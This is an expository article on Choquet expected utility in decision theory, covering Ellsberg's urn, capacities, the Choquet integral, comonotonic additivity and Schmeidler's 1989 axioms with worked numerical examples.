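# Choquet expected utility: its axioms, its representation theorem, and its place in the Gilboa–Maccheroni–Marinacci–Schmeidler framework

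## Acts, preferences, and why one probability may not be enough

Choquet expected utility (CEU) is a theory of choice for people who do not know the probabilities of the events that matter to them. The economic theorist David Schmeidler published it in 1989; Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022), in *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory*, date the first draft to 1982. In the standard theory, a person gives every possible result a utility, which is a number for how good it is, gives every event a probability, and ranks options by their average utility, weighted by those probabilities. Schmeidler kept the utilities but dropped the requirement that probabilities be additive, so the weights a person puts on an event and on its opposite may sum to less than one. The theory is named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, who worked out in the early 1950s how to take averages with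 such weights.

Ordinary decisions can involve unknown probabilities. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) describes a couple, John and Lisa, both 70-year-old smokers, who are considering extra insurance against heart disease and look up their ten-year risk. Given the same medical data, five online calculators put John's risk between 25% and 53% and Lisa's between 11% and 27%. Bayesians hold that John should still settle on his own probability and act on it. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight doubted that every uncertainty can be given such a number, and he reserved the word "risk" for cases where the probabilities are known or can be calculated. Decision theorists now use the term *ambiguity* for cases where a person lacks the information to fix a single probability.

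### States, acts and preferences

A *state* is one full description of how the uncertainty resolves. Exactly one state occurs, and the decision maker does not control which. An *event* is a set of states. An *act* is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. For John there might be just two states, one in which he develops heart disease within ten years and one in which he does not. Buying the policy is the act that leaves him ill but compensated in the first state and healthy but poorer by the premium in the second. Declining it is a different act on the same two states. A decision problem can be written as a table with a column for each state and a row for each act, and the decision maker chooses a row.

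Tastes and beliefs both enter the theory through a single preference relation, ≿. The expression f ≿ g means that the person finds act f at least as good as act g. Strict preference, f ≻ g, means that f ≿ g holds and g ≿ f does not; indifference, f ∼ g, means that both hold. The theory starts from preferences because an observer can see choices, at least in principle, but not utilities or subjective probabilities.

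A formula V that attaches a number V(f) to each act *represents* the preference when

f ≿ g if and only if V(f) ≥ V(g).

Only the order of the numbers V assigns matters, so if V represents a preference, 2V and V³ do too. A representation theorem proves that a preference ≿ satisfies a list of conditions, called axioms, exactly when some formula of a stated type represents it. The person need not compute the formula. The theorem lets us assess the formula by assessing the axioms, which we can check one at a time against actual or imagined choices.

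### The Anscombe–Aumann theorem

Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann proposed in 1963 that the consequences of acts should be lotteries, and Peter Fishburn simplified their construction in 1970. Schmeidler used Fishburn's version, which begins with a set X of outcomes, such as sums of money. A *lottery* is a probability distribution, with known probabilities, over finitely many outcomes. An *act* f assigns a lottery f(s) to each state s and takes only finitely many values. HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* gives the traditional illustration, in which a horse race with unknown odds decides which roulette wheel, with known odds, one gets to spin. A *constant act* gives the same lottery in every state.

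This setup lets us mix acts. For a known weight α between 0 and 1, the *mixture* αf + (1−α)h is the act that gives the lottery αf(s) + (1−α)h(s) in each state s. Suppose f pays €1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise, while h pays €1 if it stays dry and nothing otherwise. Their half-and-half mixture gives a 50% chance of €1 whether or not it rains, so it is a constant act even though f and h are not.

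In Leonard Savage's 1954 setting, an act assigns each state an outcome rather than a lottery, so every probability must be derived from the preference. Savage's theorem needs infinitely many states to do this, while Anscombe and Aumann's works with as few as two or three.

Their theorem uses five axioms.

- Order: ≿ is complete (for any two acts, f ≿ g or g ≿ f) and transitive.
- Continuity: if f ≻ g ≻ h, then there are weights α and β strictly between 0 and 1 with αf + (1−α)h ≻ g ≻ βf + (1−β)h.
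- Monotonicity: if f(s) ≿ g(s) in every state s, then f ≿ g.
- Nontriviality: f ≻ g for at least one pair of acts.
- Independence: mixing two acts with a third, in the same proportions, never changes how they rank. In symbols, αf + (1−α)h ≿ αg + (1−α)h holds exactly when f ≿ g does, whatever the acts f, g and h and whatever the weight α strictly between 0 and 1.

A preference satisfies all five exactly when there are a nonconstant utility u on outcomes and an additive probability p on events such that

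V(f) = ∫ u(f(s)) dp(s)

represents it. Here u(P) stands for the expected utility of a lottery P, the sum of P(x)u(x) over its outcomes x. With finitely many states the integral is just the sum of p(s)u(f(s)). The probability p is unique, and u is unique up to scale and origin. A utility of this sort is a von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility, after the two founders of expected utility theory for lotteries, and the whole rule is *subjective expected utility* (SEU).

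Independence is the most important axiom. The usual argument for it supposes that you choose between f and g, and then a wheel is spun. With probability 1−α you get h whatever you chose, and otherwise you get the act you chose. Your choice matters only in the second case, so you should choose as you would without the wheel.

Independence is also the axiom that makes beliefs add up. Suppose a person prefers €1 to nothing. For any event E, continuity and monotonicity guarantee that some known chance of €1, call it p(E), is exactly as good to that person as a bet paying €1 if E happens. Now take two events E and F that cannot both happen, and mix the bets on them half and half. The mixture gives a 50% chance of €1 in every state in E or F, and nothing in other states. Mixing the bet on "E or F" half and half with getting nothing gives the same act. Independence lets us replace each bet in a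 mixture with its equivalent known chance, so the act is as good as a ½p(E) + ½p(F) chance of €1, and also as good as a ½p(E or F) chance. So p(E or F) = p(E) + p(F). A model of beliefs that do not add up has to weaken independence.

As Karni and colleagues explain, p is unique only under the convention that utility does not vary with the state. Without that convention, one can multiply each p(s) by some positive number c(s), rescale so that the total is one again, and divide the utility in state s by c(s), and every act keeps its rank. Monotonicity presupposes something similar, that the person ranks lotteries the same way in every state. Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Savage about a man whose beloved wife faces a dangerous operation. The man may think her survival exactly as likely as heads on a coin and still prefer betting $100 on her survival to betting it on heads, because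 the money would be worth little to him if she died. CEU keeps state-independent utility, so it has the same difficulty.

### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg asked what it would mean for someone not to have probabilities. He used a test from Frank Ramsey and Savage, which finds out which of two events a person thinks more likely by asking which one they would rather stake a prize on. If the person's answers obey Savage's axioms, we can recover probabilities from them. Ellsberg claimed that in certain situations many reasonable people give answers that violate the axioms, and stand by those answers on reflection.

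His best-known case needs a single urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red. The other 60 are yellow or green, in a proportion that nobody reveals. (The colours vary from one telling to the next; these are the ones Karni and colleagues use.) Someone will draw one ball, and there are four bets on it, with payoffs in euros:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Yellow (0 to 60) | Green (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
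| r: red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y: yellow | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| rg: red or green | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| yg: yellow or green | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Offered r or y, most people take r. It wins with a chance of exactly 1/3, while the chance for y could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Offered rg or yg, most people take yg, which wins with a chance of exactly 2/3, against anything from 1/3 to 1 for rg. Both choices favour the bet with known odds. No additive probability p fits the pair:

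r ≻ y requires p(red) > p(yellow).

yg ≻ rg requires p(yellow) + p(green) > p(red) + p(green), and so p(yellow) > p(red).

The contradiction in these two lines doesn't depend on there being 30 red balls or on how much the person likes money, as long as they prefer €1 to nothing. The 30 red balls only explain why people choose this way.

Mixtures show where independence fails. Given r ≻ y, independence requires ½r + ½g ≻ ½y + ½g, where g is a bet on green. State by state, these mixtures are the same acts as rg and yg, each mixed half and half with nothing. Applying independence in the other direction removes the "nothing" and gives rg ≻ yg, the opposite of what people choose. Mixing g with y cancels the ignorance about yellow and green, so the mixture wins with a chance of exactly 1/3. Mixing g with r brings that ignorance in, so the chance is somewhere between 1/6 and 1/2. The argument about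 the wheel did not allow for a third act that hedges only one side of a comparison.

A number of experiments have found Ellsberg's pattern in people's choices. Ellsberg's own evidence was only informal. He had asked many people a related question, "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", about one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. The majority preferred to bet on the urn with the known ratio whichever colour carried the prize, a small minority preferred the other urn, and some were indifferent.

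One can accept all this and still defend SEU as a standard of good reasoning. By Ellsberg's account, Howard Raiffa thought people might simply need more drill in the axioms. A better defence is that someone facing the urn of unknown ratio can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. The chance of winning is then 50% whatever the urn contains, so there seems to be no reason to pay extra for the known urn. Gilboa and Marinacci answer that most uncertainties lack the symmetry of balls of two colours. Someone who wonders whether the globe will warm by four degrees within ten years cannot put the probability at 50% on the ground that it either will or won't. This is a fair reply, but it makes the urn only an illustration, and the case against a single probability then rests on situations where any particular number would be arbitrary.

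### Schmeidler's coins

That was closer to Schmeidler's own concern, which was not mainly to explain experimental findings. He approached the problem through an example with two coins. Someone has flipped the first many times, with about as many heads as tails, and nobody has tested the second. A sensible person may well give ½ as the probability of heads for both, relying on evidence for the first coin but only on symmetry for the second. Savage had noticed the difference too. He wrote that there are some probability relations "about which we feel relatively 'sure'", and complained that he knew of no way to make the notion less vague.

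As a decision problem, the example has four states, HH, HT, TH and TT, where the first letter is the result of the tested coin. A €1 bet on heads wins in HH and HT if it is on the tested coin, and in HH and TH if it is on the untested one. Under SEU, anyone who gives both events probability ½ must be indifferent between the bets, yet it seems natural to prefer the tested coin. Giving heads on the untested coin a lower probability, say 0.45, would explain that preference. But additivity then gives tails on that coin probability 0.55, so the person should prefer the untested coin for a bet on tails. No additive probability is consistent with preferring the tested coin for both bets.

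Gilboa (1985), in *Expected Utility with Purely Subjective Non-Additive Probabilities*, credits the coin argument to Schmeidler and states the remedy, which is to give each side of the unknown coin a weight strictly below ½, even though one side or the other is certain to come up. The weights then form a *capacity*, a measure of belief that need not be additive, and the amount by which the two weights fall short of 1 reflects how little the person knows.

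### The papers of 1989 and 2010

Schmeidler's *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989) axiomatises CEU. It has one preference relation, represented by one utility and one capacity. In the same year, Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa published a different answer to the same problem, *maxmin expected utility*. In this model, a person's beliefs are a set of ordinary additive probabilities, or priors, and the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the set.

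*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler, 2010) uses the same Anscombe–Aumann setting as CEU, but its theorems use a set of priors and no capacities. Gilboa and colleagues mention Schmeidler's earlier non-additive model only as a forerunner. They axiomatise two preference relations at once. The objective relation covers choices that a person can convince others are right, and it may leave many pairs of acts unranked. The subjective relation covers choices that others cannot convince the person are wrong, and it ranks every pair. A single set of priors represents both relations. An act f is objectively at least as good as g when every prior gives f at least as high an expected utility as g, and subjectively at least as good when f's lowest expected utility over the set is at least as high as g's. The subjective relation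 agrees with CEU when the set of priors is the *core* of a *convex* capacity, meaning all the additive probabilities that give every event at least the weight the capacity gives it, because an act's lowest expected utility over the core then equals its CEU value.

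## Capacities and the Choquet integral

A *capacity* is a function v that assigns a number to every event, with v(∅) = 0, v(S) = 1 for the set S of all states, and v(E) ≤ v(F) whenever E ⊆ F. Every additive probability is a capacity, but a capacity need not satisfy v(E∪F) = v(E) + v(F) for disjoint events E and F. In CEU, v(E) measures the person's willingness to bet on E. A bet that yields utility 1 if E occurs and 0 otherwise is worth v(E).

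For Ellsberg's urn, R, Y and G denote the states in which the ball is red, yellow or green. The last column below gives a capacity that fits the usual choices.

| Event | Guaranteed share of the balls | Share if yellow and green are equally common | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Y, and likewise G | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| R∪Y, and likewise R∪G | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Y∪G | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

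Each value of v lies halfway between the two shares to its left. The theory does not require this, and a more cautious person's values could be closer to the guaranteed shares. The capacity is not additive, because v(Y) + v(G) is 1/3 while v(Y∪G) is 2/3. The person relies on the total for the two colours but not on any particular division of it between them.

*Expected Utility Maximization under Weakened Assumptions Consistent with Behavioral Economics* (Barnett and Ding, 2024) uses the same capacity with a prize of $100 and utility equal to the money. The bet on red is worth 33.3 and the bet on yellow 16.7, so the person prefers red. The bet on "red or green" is worth 50 and the one on "yellow or green" 66.7, so the person prefers "yellow or green", as most people do.

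### Two formulas that fail

A bet has only two possible results. For an act with more than two, it does not work to multiply the utility in each state by that state's capacity and add the products, as expected utility does with probabilities. Because v(R), v(Y) and v(G) sum to only 2/3, a sure 100 would be worth 33.3 + 16.7 + 16.7 = 66.7. Scaling the three weights up to sum to one gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which is an additive probability, so the formula reduces to SEU. Any formula with one fixed weight per state ignores the capacities of larger events such as Y∪G.

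We could instead group the states that have the same utility, and multiply each utility level by the capacity of the whole event on which it occurs. A sure 100 is then worth 100·v(S) = 100, and all four of Ellsberg's bets get the right values. But if we raise the utilities to 101 on yellow and 102 on green, leaving red at 100, no two states share a utility any more. The value falls by about a third, to 33.3 + 16.8 + 17 = 67.2, even though the act has improved.

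### The Choquet integral

The formula that works comes from a different field. Choquet, in *Theory of Capacities*, published in the mid-1950s, was studying Newtonian capacity, a measure of the size of a body that comes from the theory of electric and gravitational potential. It is not additive either. He needed a way to integrate a function against a set function of this kind, and his solution uses only events of the form "the function is at least t". For a utility profile φ with no negative values, the *Choquet integral* is

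∫ φ dv = ∫₀^∞ v({s : φ(s) ≥ t}) dt.

The right-hand side is an ordinary integral over the number t. As t rises, the event {s : φ(s) ≥ t} never grows, so its capacity never rises. The integral therefore exists, since a bounded function that never rises can always be integrated over a finite range. If v is an additive probability, the formula gives the usual expected utility, because a state with utility 70, for example, belongs to the event for every t from 0 to 70 and so contributes 70 times its probability.

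Suppose an act has utility 50 on red, 100 on yellow and 0 on green. For t up to 50, the event "utility at least t" is R∪Y, with capacity 1/2. For t between 50 and 100 it is Y alone, with capacity 1/6, and above 100 it is empty. The act is therefore worth

50·(1/6) + 50·(1/2) = 33.3.

The act can be viewed as two stacked bets, one that gives 50 units of utility if the ball is red or yellow and another that gives 50 more if it is yellow. Barnett and Ding describe this as adding up rectangles horizontally, whereas the usual integral adds them vertically.

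The same calculation works for any act with finitely many utility levels. Let the levels be x₁ > x₂ > … > xₖ, let Aᵢ be the event on which the utility is xᵢ, and set xₖ₊₁ = 0. Then

∫ φ dv = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁) · v(A₁∪…∪Aᵢ).

Utilities can also be negative, since a vNM utility has no natural zero. Marinacci and Montrucchio (2003), in *Introduction to the Mathematics of Ambiguity*, show that there is exactly one way to extend the integral to negative values so that adding a constant to every utility adds the same constant to the result:

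∫ φ dv = ∫₀^∞ v({s : φ(s) ≥ t}) dt + ∫₋∞^0 [v({s : φ(s) ≥ t}) − 1] dt.

To handle negative values, one can add a constant large enough to remove them, integrate, and then subtract the constant. If we lower every utility in the example by 100, to −50 on red, 0 on yellow and −100 on green, the value falls from 33.3 to −66.7. The finite sum gives the same answer when applied directly to the negative utilities. Cumulative prospect theory, a theory of how people actually choose, instead treats results as gains or losses relative to a reference level and takes a separate Choquet integral for each, so the position of zero affects the ranking of acts.

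### Weights that depend on the ranking

We can rearrange the finite sum to show how much weight each utility level gets:

∫ φ dv = Σᵢ xᵢ · [v(A₁∪…∪Aᵢ) − v(A₁∪…∪Aᵢ₋₁)],

where the subtracted term for i = 1 is v(∅) = 0. The weight on Aᵢ is the capacity that Aᵢ adds to the events ranked above it. No weight is negative, because v never falls when an event grows, and the weights sum to v(S) = 1.

In the example, yellow ranks first and gets weight v(Y) = 1/6. Adding red raises the capacity from 1/6 to 1/2, so red gets weight 1/3. Adding green raises it from 1/2 to 1, so green gets weight 1/2. The value is 100·(1/6) + 50·(1/3) + 0·(1/2), which is again 33.3. Green's weight is larger than v(G) = 1/6 because green comes last in this ranking. If the act gave 100 on green and 0 on yellow, green would get weight 1/6 and yellow would get 1/2.

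An act can strictly rank the three colours by utility in six ways, but this capacity produces only two sets of weights. Red always gets 1/3. Of yellow and green, the colour with the higher utility gets 1/6 and the other gets 1/2. So the person values each act as if the urn held 30 red balls, 15 balls of whichever of yellow and green has the higher utility, and 45 of the other. These weights describe how the person evaluates acts, and the person need not believe that the urn's contents depend on their choice. With n states, a capacity can produce up to n! different sets of weights, one for each strict ranking.

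The caution in this example comes from the convex capacity, not from the Choquet integral itself. Another capacity keeps v(R) = 1/3 and v(Y∪G) = 2/3 but sets v(Y) = v(G) = 1/2 and v(R∪Y) = v(R∪G) = 5/6. It gives the better of the two unknown colours weight 1/2 and the worse weight 1/6, so the person prefers to bet on yellow rather than red. At the extremes, a capacity that gives 0 to every event except S makes each act worth its lowest utility, and one that gives 1 to every nonempty event makes each act worth its highest.

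A two-state example shows how changing weights affect behaviour. Suppose that for Schmeidler's untested coin v(heads) = v(tails) = 0.4. An act with utility x on heads and y on tails is worth 0.4x + 0.6y if x ≥ y, and 0.6x + 0.4y if y ≥ x. Someone with a sure utility of 100 considers a bet that would add a if the coin lands heads and take away b if it lands tails. The bet is worth accepting only if 0.4a > 0.6b, which means the gain must be more than 1.5 times the loss. The same holds for a bet on tails, so at even odds this person turns down both sides. Under SEU, someone would turn down both sides only if the odds exactly matched their probability, which would make them indifferent. Marinacci and Montrucchio show the difference on a graph with the two utilities on its axes. The indifference curves are straight lines when v is additive; otherwise, they have a kink where the two utilities are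 equal.

If v(E) = g(P(E)) for some probability P and some function g that never decreases, the Choquet integral becomes the formula of *rank-dependent expected utility*, which John Quiggin developed to explain violations of expected utility in choices between lotteries with known probabilities. A capacity of this form cannot explain Ellsberg's urn. Preferring red to yellow requires g(P(R)) > g(P(Y)), and so P(R) > P(Y). Adding P(G) to both sides gives P(R∪G) > P(Y∪G), so g(P(R∪G)) is at least g(P(Y∪G)). The person therefore cannot strictly prefer "yellow or green" to "red or green", but in Ellsberg's choices the preference does reverse in this way when green is added to both events.

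### Comonotonic functions

Since the weights depend only on the ranking of the states, the Choquet integral works like an ordinary expected value for functions that share a ranking. Two functions φ and ψ are *comonotonic*, short for "commonly monotonic", if they never rank a pair of states in strictly opposite ways. In symbols,

(φ(s) − φ(t)) · (ψ(s) − ψ(t)) ≥ 0 for all states s and t.

Schmeidler defines comonotonic acts in the same way, but uses preference between lotteries instead of the order of numbers. Two acts f and g are comonotonic if there are no states s and t with f(s) ≻ f(t) and g(t) ≻ g(s). In CEU, two acts are comonotonic exactly when their utility profiles are comonotonic.

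Ties do not count as disagreement, so a constant function is comonotonic with every function. Two functions that rank the states in opposite ways are therefore both comonotonic with any constant, so comonotonicity is not transitive. This is why a condition on three acts has to require that every pair be comonotonic.

The table below uses the capacity for Ellsberg's urn. The function φ is the utility profile from the earlier example.

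| Function | Red | Yellow | Green | Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 50 | 100 | 0 | 33.3 |
| ψ | 20 | 80 | 20 | 30 |
| χ | 50 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 |
| φ + ψ | 70 | 180 | 20 | 63.3 |
| φ + χ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

φ and ψ are comonotonic. Both are highest on yellow, and although φ is higher on red than on green, ψ is the same on both. Their integrals add up exactly: 33.3 + 30 = 63.3. φ and χ are not comonotonic, since φ is higher on yellow than on green and χ is the other way round. Their separate integrals sum to 66.7, but the integral of their sum is 100. Each is a good hedge for the other, and together they leave nothing that depends on the unknown proportion.

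The general result is that

∫ (φ + ψ) dv = ∫ φ dv + ∫ ψ dv whenever φ and ψ are comonotonic.

Marinacci and Montrucchio credit this theorem to Dellacherie's *Quelques commentaires sur les prolongements de capacités* (1971), which Schmeidler cites with the date 1970. With finitely many states, the proof is short. List the states s₁, …, sₙ so that φ + ψ never rises along the list. Then φ never rises along it either. If φ were lower at some state than at a later one, comonotonicity would mean that ψ was no higher at the earlier state, and so φ + ψ would be lower there, which contradicts the order of the list. The same argument applies to ψ. Now give each state the capacity that it adds to those before it:

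p(sᵢ) = v({s₁, …, sᵢ}) − v({s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁}).

These numbers are nonnegative and sum to one, so p is an additive probability. φ, ψ and φ + ψ all follow the order of the list, so the Choquet integral of each is its expected value under p. Ties make no difference, because states with the same utility contribute only through their total weight. Expectation under a single probability is additive, so the integral of φ + ψ is the sum of the integrals of φ and ψ. For φ and ψ in the table, p gives 1/6 to yellow, 1/3 to red and 1/2 to green.

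If there are infinitely many states, the same proof covers the utility profiles of acts, which take only finitely many values, once we replace the single states with the events on which both functions are constant. Marinacci and Montrucchio prove the theorem for all bounded functions whose sum is also measurable. They first show that two functions φ and ψ are comonotonic exactly when the events "φ is at least t" and "ψ is at least t", taken over all t, form a *chain*, meaning that of any two of these events one contains the other. They then show that for any chain there is an additive measure that agrees with v on every event in it, so a capacity can fail to be additive only when we compare events that do not nest.

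For a particular capacity, the integral may also be additive for some functions that are not comonotonic. For example, a bet on red is higher on red and a bet on yellow is higher on yellow, but v(R) + v(Y) = 1/2 = v(R∪Y). The weights here change only when yellow and green swap ranks, and the two bets don't rank that pair in opposite ways. But Bassanezi and Greco proved that no wider condition than comonotonicity works for every capacity. If two functions rank some states s and t in opposite ways, additivity fails for the capacity that gives 1 to every event containing both s and t, and 0 to every other event. The integral of a function is then the lower of its values at s and t. With s = R and t = Y, the bet on red and the bet on yellow each have an integral of 0, while their sum has an integral of 1.

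### Other properties of the integral

The proof of the representation theorem uses several more properties. Here 1_E is the function that equals 1 on the event E and 0 elsewhere.

- Value on events: ∫ 1_E dv = v(E). The integral therefore determines the capacity.
- Monotonicity: if φ(s) ≥ ψ(s) in every state s, then ∫ φ dv ≥ ∫ ψ dv. The reason is that the event "φ is at least t" always contains the event "ψ is at least t".
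- Positive homogeneity: ∫ αφ dv = α ∫ φ dv for every number α ≥ 0.
- Translation by constants: ∫ (φ + c) dv = ∫ φ dv + c for every number c. This is a special case of comonotonic additivity, because a constant is comonotonic with every function.

By homogeneity and translation, replacing u by au + b, with a > 0, changes the value V of every act to aV + b and leaves the ranking of acts unchanged, so the choice of scale and origin for utility does not matter. Monotonicity and translation also rule out sudden jumps in value. If φ and ψ never differ by more than ε in any state, then φ ≤ ψ + ε and ψ ≤ φ + ε, so their integrals differ by at most ε. The formula that grouped states with equal utilities violated this bound when an improvement of one or two units reduced the act's value by a third.

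Homogeneity does not extend to negative multiples, because changing the sign of a function reverses its ranking of the states. In Ellsberg's urn, a gain of 1 if the ball is yellow is worth 1/6, but a loss of 1 in the same event is worth −1/2, because yellow is then the worst state and its weight is 1 − v(R∪G). If utility is linear in money, this person would pay at most €0.17 for a ticket that pays €1 on yellow, but would want at least €0.50 to issue one. Under SEU, both prices would equal the probability of yellow. In general, −∫ (−φ) dv is the Choquet integral of φ under the *dual* capacity, which gives each event E the value 1 − v(Eᶜ), where Eᶜ is the complement of E.

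Choquet listed only a few of these properties. He noted that his integral is nonnegative for the nonnegative functions he considered, increases with the function, and is positively homogeneous, but he warned that some functionals with all three properties are not Choquet integrals. An example is the square root of the expected squared utility. It rises with the utilities and doubles when they double, but adding a constant to every utility does not in general add that constant to the result. The missing condition is comonotonic additivity. Schmeidler proved in 1986 that every monotone functional that is additive on comonotonic functions is a Choquet integral.

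## The axioms of Choquet expected utility and what each one does

Comonotonic additivity is a property of a formula, but an observer sees only choices. To derive the formula from choices, Schmeidler kept four of the five Anscombe–Aumann axioms and weakened the fifth, independence. His 1989 theorem requires a preference ≿ on acts to satisfy the following axioms.

- Weak order: ≿ is complete and transitive.
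- Comonotonic independence: if f ≻ g, and every two of the acts f, g and h are comonotonic, then αf + (1−α)h ≻ αg + (1−α)h for every weight α strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if f ≻ g ≻ h, then some mixture of f and h, with positive weight on both, is better than g, and another is worse.
- Monotonicity: if f(s) ≿ g(s) in every state s, then f ≿ g.
- Nondegeneracy: f ≻ g for at least one pair of acts.

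A preference satisfies all five exactly when there are a nonconstant vNM utility u and a capacity v such that

V(f) = ∫ u(f(s)) dv(s)

represents it. The capacity is unique, and u is unique up to scale and origin. The proof that the axioms suffice uses all five of them, and none follows from the other four. For each axiom there is a preference that violates it and satisfies the rest.

### Weak order and continuity

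Any rule that ranks acts by giving each one a single number produces a complete and transitive ranking, so Choquet expected utility must assume weak order. The axiom is still demanding, because it requires someone who lacks the information to form a probability to compare any two acts, however little they know about either.

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of rain at 40% and another at 60%. A person strictly prefers f to g if f has the higher expected utility under both forecasts, is indifferent if the two acts tie under both, and otherwise leaves the pair unranked. A bet with utility 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't has an expected utility of 0.4 or 0.6, so the person cannot rank it against a sure utility of 0.5. This preference is incomplete, but it satisfies the other four axioms and even full independence. Treating all unranked pairs as indifferent would restore completeness but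 violate transitivity, because the person would be indifferent between the bet and a sure 0.5, and between the bet and a sure 0.45, while still preferring 0.5 to 0.45.

Continuity rules out giving one consideration absolute priority over another. Someone who compares acts by their utility if a coin lands heads, and looks at tails only to break ties, violates it. With the utility on heads written first, this person has (1, 0) ≻ (0, 1) ≻ (0, 0). Continuity then requires some positive β with (0, 1) ≻ (β, 0), but the person prefers (β, 0) however small β is. No real number can represent the value of (0, 1), because it would have to be above zero and below every positive number. Together with monotonicity, continuity guarantees that every act has a certainty equivalent, a sure utility level as good as the act. In CEU that level is the act's Choquet integral.

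An axiom like continuity can have substantive consequences, even though no finite list of choices could refute it. Schmeidler showed this in his first publication on decision theory, a one-page article of 1971. As Karni and colleagues recount, he considered a transitive preference on a connected space, with at least one strict preference. He assumed that, for any given option, the sets of strictly better and strictly worse options are open, and the sets of options at least as good and at most as good are closed. He then proved that the preference must be complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of options. The continuity axiom of CEU is weaker than these assumptions, so the person with two forecasters can satisfy it, and the theory has to assume completeness separately.

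### Monotonicity and nondegeneracy

If two acts give equally good lotteries in every state, monotonicity makes them indifferent. The value of an act therefore depends only on its utility profile, and we can write V(f) = I(u(f)) for some functional I on profiles. Without monotonicity, the utility of the same outcome could change from state to state. Karni and colleagues give the example of a fur coat and a short-sleeved shirt. Suppose cold and hot weather are equally likely, the coat is worth 3 in the cold and 0 in the heat, and the shirt is worth 1 in either. Always getting the coat is worth 1.5 on average and always getting the shirt is worth 1, so the coat is better as a constant act. Monotonicity then requires that always getting the coat be at least as good as getting the coat when it is cold and the shirt when it is hot. But the second act is worth 2 on average, so this person violates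 monotonicity while maximising an ordinary average and satisfying every other axiom.

Nothing is wrong with this person's reasoning, so monotonicity is better seen as a restriction on the problems the theory covers than as a standard of good sense. Comonotonicity depends on the same restriction. *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (2026) notes that if each state has its own utility index, calling someone better off in state s than in state t is meaningless until one fixes how the scales compare.

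Monotonicity also keeps the capacity monotone. *Integral representation without additivity* (Schmeidler 1986) proves, without assuming monotonicity, that a functional which changes only slightly when all the utilities change slightly is a Choquet integral exactly when it is additive on comonotonic functions. The set function v may then fall as an event grows. For example, suppose an act with utility x on heads and y on tails is valued at 2x − y. A constant c is worth c, and the other four axioms hold. But v(heads) is 2, which is more than the value 1 of the whole state space, and v(tails) is −1, so this person prefers a sure utility of 0 to an act that yields 1 on tails and 0 on heads.

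Nondegeneracy excludes only the person who is indifferent among all acts. That person satisfies the other axioms trivially, but a constant utility represents their preference with any capacity, so we cannot infer their beliefs from their choices. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) needed the axiom for the same reason in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. In their theorem, the set of priors is unique only if the person strictly prefers some act to another.

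### Comonotonic independence and hedging

All constant acts are comonotonic, so comonotonic independence applies to them as the full independence axiom. Together with weak order and continuity, it satisfies the conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which gives the utility u. A CEU maximiser therefore follows expected utility when choosing between lotteries with known probabilities, and CEU in this form cannot explain violations of expected utility in those choices.

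For acts that depend on the state, the axiom allows hedging to be valuable. If two states have a capacity of 0.3 each, and f has utilities (1, 0) and g has utilities (0, 1), then each act is worth 0.3. Their half-and-half mixture has utility ½ in both states, so it is worth 0.5. Since f and g are equally good, full independence would make this mixture only as good as the mixture of g with itself, which is g and is worth 0.3.

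The same thing happens with a strict preference. If we reduce the prize in g to 0.9, g is worth 0.27 and f ≻ g. Mixing each act half and half with f reverses this ranking. Mixing f with itself leaves 0.3, while mixing g with f gives (0.5, 0.45), which is worth 0.45 + 0.05·0.3 = 0.465.

With this capacity, the value of any act with utilities x and y is

I(x, y) = (x + y)/2 − 0.2·|x − y|.

The person takes the plain average of the utilities in the two states and subtracts a penalty proportional to the size of the difference between them. In the original f and g the differences are 1 and −1, so mixing cancels them and removes the penalty. If two acts are comonotonic, their differences have the same sign or at least one is zero. The size of the difference in their half-and-half mixture is then the average of the sizes of their differences, so the mixture's penalty is the average of their penalties.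 For example, an act with utilities (0.8, 0.4) is worth 0.52. Its half-and-half mixture with (1, 0) is (0.9, 0.2), which is worth 0.41, halfway between 0.52 and 0.3, the value of (1, 0). Comonotonic additivity gives the same result with more than two states.

The argument that Ellsberg's choices violate full independence mixes the bets on red and on yellow with a bet on green. Any two of these three bets rank some pair of colours in opposite ways, so comonotonic independence does not apply to them and the contradiction disappears.

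*Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) accordingly describes the axiom, very roughly, as independence limited to cases without hedging effects, a notion it takes from Peter Wakker. In *Characterizing Optimism and Pessimism Directly through Comonotonicity*, Wakker (1990) also used the idea to describe cautious people. If a person prefers f to g, and g is comonotonic with h, his condition of pessimism-independence requires them to prefer the mixture of f and h to the mixture of g and h, whether or not f is comonotonic with h. Mixing with h doesn't hedge g, and if it hedges f, a pessimist can only like f's mixture more. The person with 0.3 on each state satisfies this condition, while someone who enjoys uncertainty may violate it, because hedging makes f less attractive to them.

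### Three strengths of independence

Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened independence further, to *certainty independence*, or C-independence. It requires that mixing two acts f and g with a constant act h, in the same proportions, never change which of them is strictly better. In symbols, αf + (1−α)h ≻ αg + (1−α)h holds exactly when f ≻ g does, for every weight α strictly between 0 and 1.

| Axiom | Condition on the acts | Rules that satisfy it |
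|---|---|---|
| Full independence | None | SEU |
| Comonotonic independence | f, g and h pairwise comonotonic | SEU, CEU |
| Certainty independence | h constant | SEU, CEU, maxmin expected utility |

Full independence implies comonotonic independence because it imposes the same condition on every three acts, not only on those that are pairwise comonotonic. Wakker, Erev and Weber (1994), in *Comonotonic Independence*, call the difference between the two axioms the exact demarcation between expected utility and the rank-dependent theories.

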